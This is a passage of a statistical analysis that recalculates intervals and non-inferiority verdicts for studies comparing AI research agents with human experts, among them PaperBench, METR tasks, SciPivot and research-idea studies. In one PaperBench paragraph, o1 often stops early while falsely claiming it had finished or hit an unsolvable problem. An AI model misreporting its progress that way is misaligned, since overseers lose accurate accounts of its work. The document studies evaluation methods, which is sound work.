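The multiplier t falls from 12.7 with two units to 4.3 with three and 2.1 with twenty. The smallest passing margin is the lower limit of the interval with its sign reversed, so a lower limit of −12 means the AI passes at any margin above 12. If the lower limit is above zero, the AI is superior and passes at every margin.

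For scores, the same rule sets two margins in every case. The narrow margin is a tenth of the experts' gain over the starting point, which is close to what most people mean by "matches". The wide margin is half of that gain, like the FDA's usual margin for heart drugs. Using the same two fractions throughout prevents anyone from tailoring the margin to each result, although the margins were still set after the studies had finished. The rule uses the experts' observed gain instead of the lower confidence limit of that gain, which slightly favours the AI.

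Reports often omit the spread s. The analyst must then assume a value, preferably from similar data, and vary it. If every plausible value leads to the same verdict, the missing figure does not matter. Otherwise, it helps to know the spread at which the verdict changes.

The intervals, margins and verdicts below are recalculations from published scores. The original researchers did not report them.

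### PaperBench: experts ahead on three papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without looking at the original code. With help from each paper's authors, the researchers broke the work down into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. A submission's score is the weighted share of requirements it passes. Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours, so a language model did the grading.

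Eight people who held or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning provided the human baseline. They made three independent attempts at each of four of the papers, working part-time over four weeks, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, the researchers kept only the best attempt at each paper and let the person who made it continue. One paper has no human score beyond 24 hours, so the main comparison covers the other three.

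On those three papers, the experts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work and OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%, a difference d̂ of −14.8 points. Starace and colleagues concluded that models did not yet outperform the human baseline. That claim is modest and clearly true of these scores. The stronger conclusion that AI was worse than experts at replicating papers is a rule-out claim and needs an interval.

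The independent unit is the paper, because both sides' results on a paper depend on how hard it is to replicate. Starace and colleagues suggest that counting papers can be misleading, since each one tests hundreds of requirements, and these do make each paper's score more precise. But the requirements within a paper are not independent. If a submission's data-loading code is broken, for instance, it may fail dozens of them at once. Treating about 1,250 requirements on three papers as independent would give an interval from −18.5 to −11.1 points, which is much too narrow.

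Starace and colleagues published the experts' scores on individual papers only in a graph, but the AI scores give a reasonable estimate of how much the gap between an expert and an AI varies from paper to paper. Across all 20 papers, the gap between o1's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. The gap between an expert and an AI is unlikely to vary much less, so 10 points is a sensible central assumption for its standard deviation.

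| Assumed spread of the gap | 95% interval for d | Smallest passing margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −27.2 to −2.4 | 27.2 |
| 10 points | −39.6 to +10.0 | 39.6 |
| 15 points | −52.1 to +22.5 | 52.1 |

An empty submission scores zero, so the experts' gain is 41.4 points, the narrow margin is 4.1 and the wide one is 20.7. The AI fails the non-inferiority test at both margins with all three spreads. The rule-out claim also fails, even at the narrow margin, where it would hold only with a spread below about 4.3 points, less than half the AI systems' observed spread. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, despite a gap of almost 15 points.

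If experts had attempted all 20 papers with a spread of 10 points, the interval would have extended 4.7 points on either side of d̂ instead of 24.8. At the $150 an hour that some other studies paid, one 48-hour attempt at each paper would have cost about $144,000.

### The best of three people against an average

The experts' score comes from the most promising of three attempts at each paper, while o1's appears to be an average over three runs. The experts' average at 48 hours is unknown because two of the three people stopped after a week. If scores for attempts at the same paper had a standard deviation of 10 points, choosing the best of three would raise the expected score by about 8.5 points, more than half the gap.

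A fairer comparison would also give o1 its best run. In the 12-hour runs on all 20 papers, o1 averaged 24.4%, but its best run on each paper averaged 29.8%. If the longer runs used for the human comparison varied by the same amount, this change alone would reduce the experts' lead from 14.8 points to about 9.

The result also depended on the time limit. o1 led in the early hours, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the experts overtook it after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that the experts started slowly because they were reading the paper. With the same people, model and papers, a study that ended after a few hours could have reported that AI was better than doctoral researchers.

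The harness, the software that prompts a model and lets it use tools, also affected the scores. In the first version, o1 often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it could not solve. Removing the ability to stop early raised o1's average over all 20 papers from 13.2% to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%. A claim that AI matches experts therefore has to be about a particular model in a particular harness.

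The judge's errors probably made the experts' lead look smaller than it was. On a separate set of submissions, the judge agreed with human graders on 83% of requirements. If it made mistakes equally often on human and AI work, and equally often in both directions, the recorded gap would be 66% of the true one, and the experts' true lead would be about 22 points. Correcting for this would also widen the interval by half, so the result would still be inconclusive.

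The experts fell well short of a full replication. They passed 72.4% of the requirements for writing code, but only 20.4% of those for running it and 8.9% of those for reproducing the paper's results. Good researchers would be hard to distinguish from poor ones on the reproduction requirements within 48 hours, because both would score near zero.

### Can later AI scores use the 2025 baseline?

AI scores on PaperBench have risen since. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a team of AI agents that keep plans, code and records of failed experiments in shared files. AiScientist averaged 33.7% on all 20 papers with the GLM-5 model, and OpenAI's Codex agent averaged 29.5% with GPT-5.5. Comparing 33.7% with the experts' 41.4% is not enough to conclude that AI has closed about half of the gap.

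The two figures come from different papers, though. AiScientist's scores on individual papers ranged from 8% to 61%. Its average on three papers could be anywhere from 11% to 56%, depending on which three were chosen, and the experts' 41.4% lies well inside that range. AiScientist may therefore be ahead of the experts or far behind them on the three papers that the experts attempted.

The introduction to the AiScientist study has the same mismatch. It compares a best agent score of 21% with 41% for the experts, but the 21% is an average over 20 papers, while the 41% covers only three. On those three papers, o1 scored 26.6%, so this comparison overstates the original gap by more than 5 points.

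The judge has changed too, from o3-mini to GPT-5.4. Suppose a submission truly meets 35% of the requirements. A judge that wrongly passes 17% of the unmet requirements and wrongly fails 17% of the met ones would score it at about 40%, because there are more unmet requirements to wrongly pass. If both error rates were 5%, the score would be 36.5%. A more accurate judge could therefore lower the AI's score even if the AI's work stayed the same.

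If Starace and colleagues kept the experts' submissions, a valid comparison would be cheap. The new judge cost about $832 for 20 submissions, so regrading the experts' three would cost roughly $125. Evaluators could then run the new agents on the same three papers for 48 hours and select one of three runs after the same amount of time as for the experts. Even then, three papers would give a wide confidence interval, and the baseline would still be people using AI assistants from early 2025.

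The data on AiScientist and Codex are more useful for comparing the two systems with each other, because both attempted every paper. AiScientist leads by an average of 4.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +8.9. The difference has a standard deviation of 9.9 points across papers, close to the value assumed for the experts. AiScientist is therefore non-inferior to Codex at a narrow margin of 2.9 points, a tenth of Codex's score, but not quite shown to be superior. This result does not measure how either system compares with experts, but it shows that 20 shared tasks can be enough to establish non-inferiority.

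PaperBench is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI's limits. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limitation found in one model is evidence only about that model at that time, but a demonstrated ability lasts because later models add to it. By that reasoning, even a firm rule-out verdict on o1 would not apply to a model from 2026. A parity verdict would last longer, unless the experts had also improved.

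### A large lead over two people

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from answers supplied by a weaker one, some of which are wrong. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. The usual score is the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak answers − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

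If the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model gets 80% right after training on correct answers but 70% after training on the weak model's answers, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than the weak model, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as when trained on correct answers.

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' April 2026 study, AI agents outperformed two of the researchers, who had spent seven days on this problem. Kirgis and colleagues call the result an improvement over "a bounded human comparison".

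A large lead does show that the agents found methods that scored higher than what two competent people achieved in a week. A program scored the results automatically, so neither side could win by writing more persuasively. That may be enough evidence for someone who wants a better method for this exact problem.

Outscoring the experts in a study is much weaker evidence about researchers in general than about those experts. If an AI outscores two independently chosen experts, we can be 95% confident only that it would outscore at least 22% of such experts. If the two worked as a team, the study has one human score, and the figure falls to 5%. These percentages depend only on how many human scores the AI beat, so a larger lead would not raise them.

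An interval for d would take the size of the lead into account, but two people give little information about the spread. With a multiplier of 12.7, the lower limit is above zero only if the AI's lead is more than 6.4 times the difference between the two people's scores. Even with about the largest lead the scale normally allows, where the agents score 1 and the humans average 0, the two humans' scores would have to be within 0.16 of each other. With a single team score, calculating an interval requires assuming a spread.

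A large lead is more informative with an outside estimate of how much research teams' scores vary. Suppose experience with similar projects suggested a standard deviation of 0.2. A lead of 0.39 over one team would then be enough to show that the agents beat the average team. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the lead would have to be 0.59. A reader who finds the lead convincing is probably making an assumption like this, and it may be reasonable.

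None of these calculations extends the claim beyond weak-to-strong training. The study covers only one problem, so it gives no information about how the gap between AI and researchers varies across problems. More people, more agents or more days on the same problem would not change that. The task also suits AI because the agents can try many ideas and get a score for each, which is possible in few research problems.

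Kirgis and colleagues list two more tasks on which other teams reported that AI agents beat human experts: speeding up the training of a small language model and improving the software that runs automated experiments. The agents won all three tasks, but if each task counts as one independent unit, equally good agents and experts would produce that result one time in eight. The evidence is weaker still because a company has less reason to publish when its agents lose to its own researchers.

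### How often AI matches or beats METR's experts

In METR's November 2026 results, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. Optimization tasks involve improving a measurable quantity, such as a program's speed.

The strength of a claim like "usually match or beat" depends on the number of tasks. Suppose "usually" means 80% of the tasks. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the share of all such tasks on which the AI would match or beat the people.

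| Tasks | AI matches or beats the people on | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

Ten tasks are too few to rule out that the AI does worse than the people on more than half of all such tasks. It would take about 20 tasks to be confident that it matches or beats them on most. These intervals include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of people.

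Ties can make "matches or beats" sound stronger than it is. If the AI wins three of ten tasks, ties on five and loses two, it matches or beats the people on eight tasks, but the people also match or beat the AI on seven.

The share of wins is also a poor guide to the average difference. If the AI is 2 points ahead on 80% of tasks and 30 points behind on the rest, d is −4.4 points, and the AI would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 4 points. Conversely, an AI that narrowly lost most tasks but won a few by many points could have a positive d.

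"Match" also needs a definition for each task. One possible rule is that the AI matches the people if it scores above the weakest of them. But if three people attempt each task and the AI's true performance is worse than theirs by one standard deviation of their scores, it would still beat the weakest of them, and so appear to match them, on about 45% of tasks. A better rule would compare the AI with the average human score, using a margin fixed in advance.

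If there are no ties, the simplest test is to count wins. RE-Bench, an earlier benchmark from METR, has seven research tasks. If the AI and the experts were equally good, the AI would win at least six tasks 6.3% of the time and all seven 0.8% of the time, so it would have to win every task to show superiority at the 2.5% level. This test ignores the size of each win, so an analyst with the full scores could do better by calculating an interval for d.

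The phrase "usually match or beat" could describe superiority, non-inferiority or an inconclusive result. To tell which, a reader needs the AI's and the experts' scores on each task, and the number of different experts who were scored.

Time horizons cannot fill this gap. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, but a model succeeds only half the time on tasks at its horizon. Whether that matches the experts depends on how often they succeed at the same tasks. At the horizon, d is −20 points if the experts succeed 70% of the time and zero if they succeed 50% of the time.

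### ParetoRSI-Gym: agents without an expert baseline

Agents can also do research work without supervision when there is no evidence that they match experts. In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents chose training data for small language models. Over five rounds, each agent searched for public datasets, trained the model on the ones it selected, and used the resulting scores to revise its choices. The goal was to improve the model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at the same time. The agents never saw the tests that determined the final scores.

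The agents worked autonomously, and the software approved all of their actions. But the main results compare the agents only with the starting models, much as a drug trial compares a treatment with a placebo, and include no scores for human data specialists. The results therefore cannot show whether agents match experts without human supervision.

The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across three base models and five subjects, measured in the round with the highest practice scores. The average gains for the three base models were about 1.7, 5.3 and 0.0 points. If the claim is about language models in general, the base model is the independent unit, and the 95% interval for the average gain is −4.5 to +9.1 points. The evidence is therefore inconclusive about whether the agent would improve a new base model.

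Much of Claude Code's average gain came from one result, the Ministral model's 14.8-point improvement on medical questions. Wang and colleagues note that the model had often failed to end its answers with the letter of an option, so part of its improvement came from learning the format rather than medicine. Without this result, Claude Code's average gain would fall from 2.3 points to about 1.4.

The models from the agents' last round were usually worse than their best ones. For Claude Code, the average gain was only 1.0 point. In 24 of 45 combinations of agent, base model and subject, performance was lower in the last round than in the round with the best practice scores. A human specialist might have stopped earlier or returned to the better version, but testing that would require a human baseline.

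The ranking of the agents also depended on the subject. Averaged over the three base models, Claude Code's final models beat those of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.1 points in programming, 2.8 in medicine and 0.7 in finance, but trailed by 2.2 in mathematics and 1.8 in science. The ranking of an agent and a human specialist would probably also vary by subject, so a developer who found parity in one subject could be wrong to claim it for the work as a whole.

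The average gain also varied with the harness. With the same DeepSeek model and the same base model, it was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in a third harness, CheetahClaw. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Adding experts to this benchmark would be fairly simple. Data specialists could have the same five rounds, training-data limit and fixed training program, with the final tests hidden from them too. Using ten base models instead of three would help as much as adding experts. If the gains varied as much as Claude Code's did, ten models would narrow the interval from 6.8 points on either side of the average to about 2.

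### The verdicts together

None of these comparisons shows that AI matches expert researchers in general, or that it is worse by more than even the narrow margin. The PaperBench interval for o1 is based on an assumed spread of 10 points.

| Comparison | Independent units | d, in points | 95% interval | Smallest passing margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with the best doctoral-level attempts, PaperBench | 3 papers | −14.8 | −39.6 to +10.0 | 39.6 | Inconclusive |
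| AiScientist with the same attempts | No matched set of papers | Unknown | None | None | Inconclusive |
| AiScientist with Codex and GPT-5.5, PaperBench | 20 papers | +4.3 | −0.3 to +8.9 | 0.3 | Non-inferior, but to another AI |
| Weak-to-strong agents with human researchers | 1 problem, 2 people | AI ahead | None without an assumed spread | None | Superior to those two people, inconclusive for other researchers |
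| Public models with METR's experts | Coding and optimization tasks | Not determined by "match or beat" | None from the phrase alone | None | Inconclusive from the phrase alone |
| Claude Code with the starting models, ParetoRSI-Gym | 3 base models | +2.3 | −4.5 to +9.1 | 4.5 | Inconclusive, and no comparison with experts |

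## Research judged by people, re-analysed

Human reviewers usually judge whether a research question was worth asking or an argument convincing, because programs can't do so reliably. The recasting method still works for comparisons based on reviewers' grades, though these grades cause problems that the running times of training scripts don't.

One problem is that reviewers usually give ordinal ratings, in which a higher number means better work but the steps between numbers may not be equal. Suppose a conference scores papers from 1 to 6 and accepts those that score at least 4. Five expert papers score 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5, and five AI papers all score 3. The AI papers have the higher average, 3.0 against 2.8, and a randomly chosen AI paper beats a randomly chosen expert paper 60% of the time. But the conference would accept two of the expert papers and none of the AI papers. Evaluators should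 therefore decide before the study which comparison matters.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If each paper has a correct verdict and each committee independently gets a share e of the verdicts wrong, the committees disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the papers, which is a quarter when e is about 15%. By the earlier formula for noisy graders, errors of that size shrink a true 20-point gap in acceptance rates to about 14 points.

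Each reviewer typically grades several items, so the grades are not independent. If every reviewer grades the same mix of AI and expert work, differences in strictness cancel out, but differences in taste remain. For example, one reviewer may enjoy the thoroughness of AI writing while another finds it tiresome. If this preference varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of half a point, then with ten reviewers this variation alone would extend the 95% interval about 0.36 points on each side of the estimate, however many papers each reviewer grades.

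Hiding who wrote the work may not prevent bias. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) hid the source of each argument from the raters, but noted that AI writing was often easy to recognise. Evaluators can rewrite everything in one style and ask reviewers to guess the source afterwards, as the heart-scan trial did.

### Wins, ties and losses

Instead of using rating scales, some studies show reviewers an AI's work next to an expert's and ask which is better. Developers may report how often the AI "wins or ties". Like "match or beat", this figure counts ties in the AI's favour, so a rate of 50% usually means the AI lost more often than it won.

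Suppose the AI wins 10% of the comparisons, ties 40% and loses 50%. Its win-or-tie rate is 50%, but the experts' is 90%, and the AI loses five times as often as it wins. Two equally good sides would each win 30% and tie 40%, so parity here would mean a win-or-tie rate of 70%. In general, if t is the share of ties, the rate at parity is

(1 + t) / 2

which is 50% only when there are no ties. Careless reviewing can therefore make the AI look better. If hurried reviewers called 90% of the pairs a tie, even an AI that lost all the others would win or tie 90% of the time.

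A better measure is the share of wins minus the share of losses, which is zero at parity however many ties there are. In the example it is −40 points. With 100 independent comparisons, the 95% interval runs from −53 to −27, so the AI would be worse than the experts by more than a 25-point margin. Counting each tie as half a win works equally well. Parity is then always 50%, and the AI scores 30%.

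### Research ideas, before and after testing

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from AI and experts. Forty-nine researchers in language processing each wrote one idea, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Seventy-nine researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without being told the source. The model is now two years old, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but its results show how differently significant and non-significant findings should be read.

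The intervals below are recalculations that treat each review as independent.

| Measure | Experts | AI | d | Approximate 95% interval | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | +0.80 | +0.34 to +1.26 | Below 0.01 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | +0.64 | +0.17 to +1.11 | 0.04 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | +0.34 | −0.09 to +0.77 | 0.67 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | +0.17 | −0.30 to +0.64 | 1.00 |
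| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | −0.27 | −0.77 to +0.23 | 1.00 |

The novelty result supports a claim of superiority, at least as judged by reviewers. The last three measures show no significant difference. The researchers corrected for running several tests by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1, so a corrected p-value of 1.00 doesn't prove equality. Before correction, the p-value for the overall score was about 0.5.

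The non-significant results are easier to interpret with a margin. It should be smaller than 0.80, since the researchers treated a gap of that size in novelty as important. With a margin of half a point, the AI is non-inferior on expected effectiveness and overall quality, but the feasibility result is inconclusive. The result for overall quality is fairly robust. Most ideas had two or more reviews, but even if the correlation between reviews of the same idea were 0.5, the lower limit would fall only to −0.43, which is still within the margin.

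However, the experts may not have submitted their best ideas. On average, they ranked their submissions in the top 43% of all their past ideas, so an AI that matched these submissions did not necessarily match the ideas the experts would have chosen to pursue.

The researchers then checked whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers scored the papers without being told whose idea it was. Between proposal and paper, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the experts' ideas overtook the AI's on several measures.

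The follow-up was too small to establish parity after execution. If the projects' average scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the confidence interval for the difference between the AI and human groups would extend about 0.6 points either side of zero, even if the groups tied exactly across the 43 projects. That is too wide for a half-point margin.

### Submitting AI papers to conferences

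AI Scientist-v2 is a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes them up. Its developers submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where the reviewers and authors did not know each other's identities. One manuscript scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

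One acceptance in three submissions gives an exact 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91% for the acceptance rate. Suppose people's papers had a 70% chance of acceptance at such a workshop and the margin were 10 points. The AI would have to show an acceptance rate above 60%. Even three acceptances out of three would not be enough, because a system with a true rate of 60% would achieve that 22% of the time. The smallest sample that could pass at the 2.5% level is eight papers, all accepted.

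Unreliable reviewing also lets weak papers through. If committees get 15% of verdicts wrong, a system whose papers all deserve rejection would have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance in ten submissions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI papers are cheap to generate, so a developer could submit many and announce only the acceptances. An acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers the developer submitted.

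The developer Intology reported that a paper by its system, Zochi, was accepted at a more demanding venue, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. This shows that a system with such help could meet the conference's standard once, but not how often it could do so or whether it could do so alone.

Larger tests need more expert reviewing, which is now scarcer than AI-written research. Gusev and Bernal Neira let groups of coding agents work in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and estimated that fully reviewing the results would take them months. They found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but the study included no expert papers for comparison, so this is not evidence of parity. An evaluator with such a backlog could mix a random sample of the AI's drafts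 with experts' drafts and ask reviewers to grade only this mixed set.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the questions behind two unpublished papers and had the original researchers grade its work, because those researchers knew the questions better than a conference referee would. They call this a shadow evaluation. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments.

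The reviewers gave the persona paper a 2 and the other paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Two failures in two attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, by the earlier exact bound. The outcome was also unsurprising given the forecasts of twelve of the study's coauthors, whose median estimate beforehand was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. At that rate, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time.

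The scores are more informative about these two papers than the number of rejections. Suppose a reviewer's score typically differs by 1 point from the average that a large panel would give. A paper with a panel average of 4 would then receive a 2 or less about 7% of the time, and a 1 less than 1% of the time. The papers were therefore probably well below the standard for acceptance. However, two scores are too few to estimate the quality of the agent's work on other questions. Their mean is 1.5, and the 95% interval extends 6.4 points on either side, which makes it wider than the scale.

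The run logs are more useful for explaining the failures. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, inconclusive tests. The agent on the persona project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded mostly by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work.

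The agents did poorly because they gave up on good ideas too early and did not recover from bad choices, which could ruin a project on almost any subject. Poor engineering was not the cause, since they ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical obstacle except one software bug. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same faults, so bad luck or one poor harness is a less likely explanation. Newer models may not have the same faults.

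The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Both facts could have lowered the scores. The agents' AI reviewer produced many of the same criticisms, which suggests that the human reviewers were not simply prejudiced. But it was given only poor papers, so this doesn't show whether it would have rated a good one highly.

The study also lacks a matching human baseline. The original researchers spent months on their questions, while the agents had six days. A rule-out claim about six days of research would require experts to work under the same limit. Evaluators could give six days to researchers who are new to the question, put their papers and the agent's into the same format, and ask the original researchers to grade them all without knowing who wrote each one. This would also show whether human researchers can do the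 work in six days.

### SciPivot's thirteen researchers

Studies can also get more judgements from experts by asking about single decisions instead of whole projects. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collected 248 such decisions from 26 projects in which senior researchers had supervised AI agents and corrected their plans. Each case in the benchmark, SciPivot, offers the agent's original plan and a version based on the researcher's correction, and the corrected plan counts as the right answer.

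Thirteen doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who were new to the projects chose the corrected plan in 182 cases (73.4%). The best model, GPT-6 Astra, chose it in 59.5% of cases at medium reasoning effort. Four other models scored between 29% and 39%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

For GPT-6 Astra, d is −13.9 points. The experts' gain over guessing is 23.4 points, so the rule from the previous section gives a narrow margin of 2.3 points and a wide one of 11.7. Sampling only 13 people adds more uncertainty if they differ greatly in skill, so the table uses several values for the standard deviation of their true accuracy.

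| What the interval allows for | 95% interval for d | Verdict at the narrow margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cases only, all independent | −21.8 to −6.0 | Worse by more than the margin |
| Cases and 13 people, spread of 5 points | −23.1 to −4.7 | Worse by more than the margin |
| Cases and 13 people, spread of 10 points | −24.4 to −3.3 | Worse by more than the margin |
| Cases and 13 people, spread of 15 points | −26.3 to −1.5 | Inconclusive |
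| 13 people, spread of 10 points, and similar cases within projects | −26.5 to −1.3 | Inconclusive |

The last row assumes that people's accuracy varies between projects as much as the model's. Every row is inconclusive at the wide margin. The next-best model at medium effort, Claude Opus 5, was 34.5 points behind the researchers, with an interval from about −46 to −23 under the last row's assumptions. It was therefore worse than them on these cases by more than the wide margin.

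GPT-6 Astra did somewhat better with more reasoning, reaching 63.5%. If we treat the cases as independent, the interval for d at that score is about −18 to −2, which is barely inconclusive at the narrow margin. But this was the best of seven settings, so the score is probably slightly too high.

These verdicts apply only to the selected cases, and the selection probably put the AI at a disadvantage, because every case comes from a decision in which a person had corrected an AI and none from one in which the AI was right and the person wrong. Sun and colleagues also kept mainly cases on which the models' answers varied, and they caution that the scores don't measure accuracy on research decisions in general.

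If such difficult cases make up a tenth of the decisions in daily work, an AI that gets 60% of them and 95% of the others right would be right 91.5% of the time overall. Researchers who get 73% of the difficult cases and 90% of the others right would be right 88.3% of the time, despite outperforming the AI on the benchmark.

The human baseline also includes AI help. Participants could ask an AI assistant to explain a project, but they made the final choice themselves. The default assistant used GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored only 29% in the main test, so participants clearly did not just copy its choices. People working entirely alone might have scored higher or lower.

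A claim about machine learning has even less support, because only 59 cases, from nine projects, are in that field. Even if these cases were independent and accuracy were the same as in the full set, the interval for d would be about ±16 points. Sun and colleagues could improve the baseline most by having more researchers answer overlapping sets of cases, which would separate differences in researchers' skill from differences in case difficulty.

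### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement to METR's tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reported that the staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

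The strength of the first finding depends on the number of designs. Even if all of them failed, it would take at least 29 independent designs to rule out a success rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that METR had few judgement tasks, which made future progress hard to predict. A parity test would also need proposals from human researchers. If METR's staff would use only one in ten of those, they would reject all five in a set of five 59% of the time, so five rejected AI proposals would be little evidence that AI is worse.

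Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This task probably used the dataset by Cooper and colleagues, which METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. The dataset contains 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics and decision theory. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including clarity and how strongly it attacked the position. A rater's error is a weighted average of the differences between their ratings and those of the main rater, Cooper.

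Three other people rated enough critiques for a comparison with GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models that Cooper and colleagues tested. In the table, d is the person's error minus GPT-5's, so a positive d means GPT-5 did better. The intervals were recalculated on the assumption that the two errors are independent.

| Person | Critiques | Person's error | GPT-5's error | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
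| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 | −0.069 | −0.093 to −0.045 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 | −0.045 | −0.085 to −0.005 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 | −0.060 | −0.095 to −0.025 |

GPT-5 was significantly worse than each of the three. Tests of non-inferiority are inconclusive in all three comparisons with a margin of 0.05, but GPT-5 is non-inferior in all three with a margin of 0.10. Cooper and colleagues described the best models as starting to approach expert performance, which fits these figures better than a claim of parity or a large gap would.

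The comparison favours the human raters because they worked together on the project and discussed large disagreements, so they probably came to read the scoring rules in similar ways. An outside philosopher might agree with Cooper less often than they did without being a worse judge of arguments.

Cooper and colleagues also compared ratings of 52 critiques with a group average. People's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and GPT-5's by 0.17. But each person's own ratings contributed to that average. If four equally good raters make independent errors, an equally good fifth rater will be about 29% further from the four's average than they are. Allowing for this would raise the people's range to about 0.10 to 0.16, much closer to GPT-5's 0.17. A fairer test would compare both the AI and each person with the average of the remaining raters.

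### Resembling experts and matching them

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI makes the same choices as human researchers. Its method, AutoHRS, uses 152 papers that ICLR selected for oral presentation in 2026. An AI agent is given part of the background to each paper, such as the earlier work it drew on, and proposes the next step. A language model then checks how many elements of the human researchers' step appear in the AI's.

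On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.29 for its closest idea per paper, 0.36 for designing experiments and 0.65 for writing up results. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, because its training data ended before the papers appeared.

A low score shows that the AI chose differently, but its choice may have been better. Two good research groups with the same reading list would also choose different projects. The AI's score of 0.29 for ideas would be close to the human level if a second group of experts scored 0.30. If that group scored 0.80, the AI's choices would be unusual, though not necessarily bad. Calculating d requires this second expert score.

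High resemblance doesn't guarantee quality either. In the shadow evaluations, both reviewers noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but they still rejected the papers. To turn AutoHRS into a test of parity, evaluators would need experts to carry out both the human and the AI plans and would then need to compare the results, as the follow-up study of research ideas did.

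## Who must prove what when a capability threshold is at stake

Most of the re-analysed comparisons are inconclusive. That may not matter much to someone choosing a research tool, but a developer that has promised stronger safeguards once its models reach expert level must decide whether to apply them while the question is still open.

In drug regulation, a company that claims its drug is non-inferior has to prove it, because if the claim were false, patients would get a worse treatment than the one they already have. With a dangerous capability, the more harmful error is usually to declare that the AI has not reached expert level when it has, so anyone who claims that the AI falls short should have to prove it.

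### Two null hypotheses

The parity claim and the rule-out claim have opposite null hypotheses.

| | Parity claim | Rule-out claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to support | d > −Δ | d < −Δ |
| Null hypothesis to reject | The AI falls short by Δ or more | The AI falls short by Δ or less |
| The data support the claim if | The lower limit is above −Δ | The upper limit is below −Δ |
| Error limited to 2.5% | Accepting an AI that falls short | Missing an AI that has reached the level |

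If −Δ lies inside the interval, the data support neither claim. When an AI solves 12 of 20 tasks and experts solve 14 of another 20, the interval for d runs from −39 to +19 points. With a 20-point margin, the AI has not been shown to match the experts because the lower limit is below −20, but the upper limit is above −20, so the result does not rule out a match either. The one-sided p-values are 0.25 for parity and 0.75 for the rule-out claim. They always add up to 1, so the same data can never support both claims.

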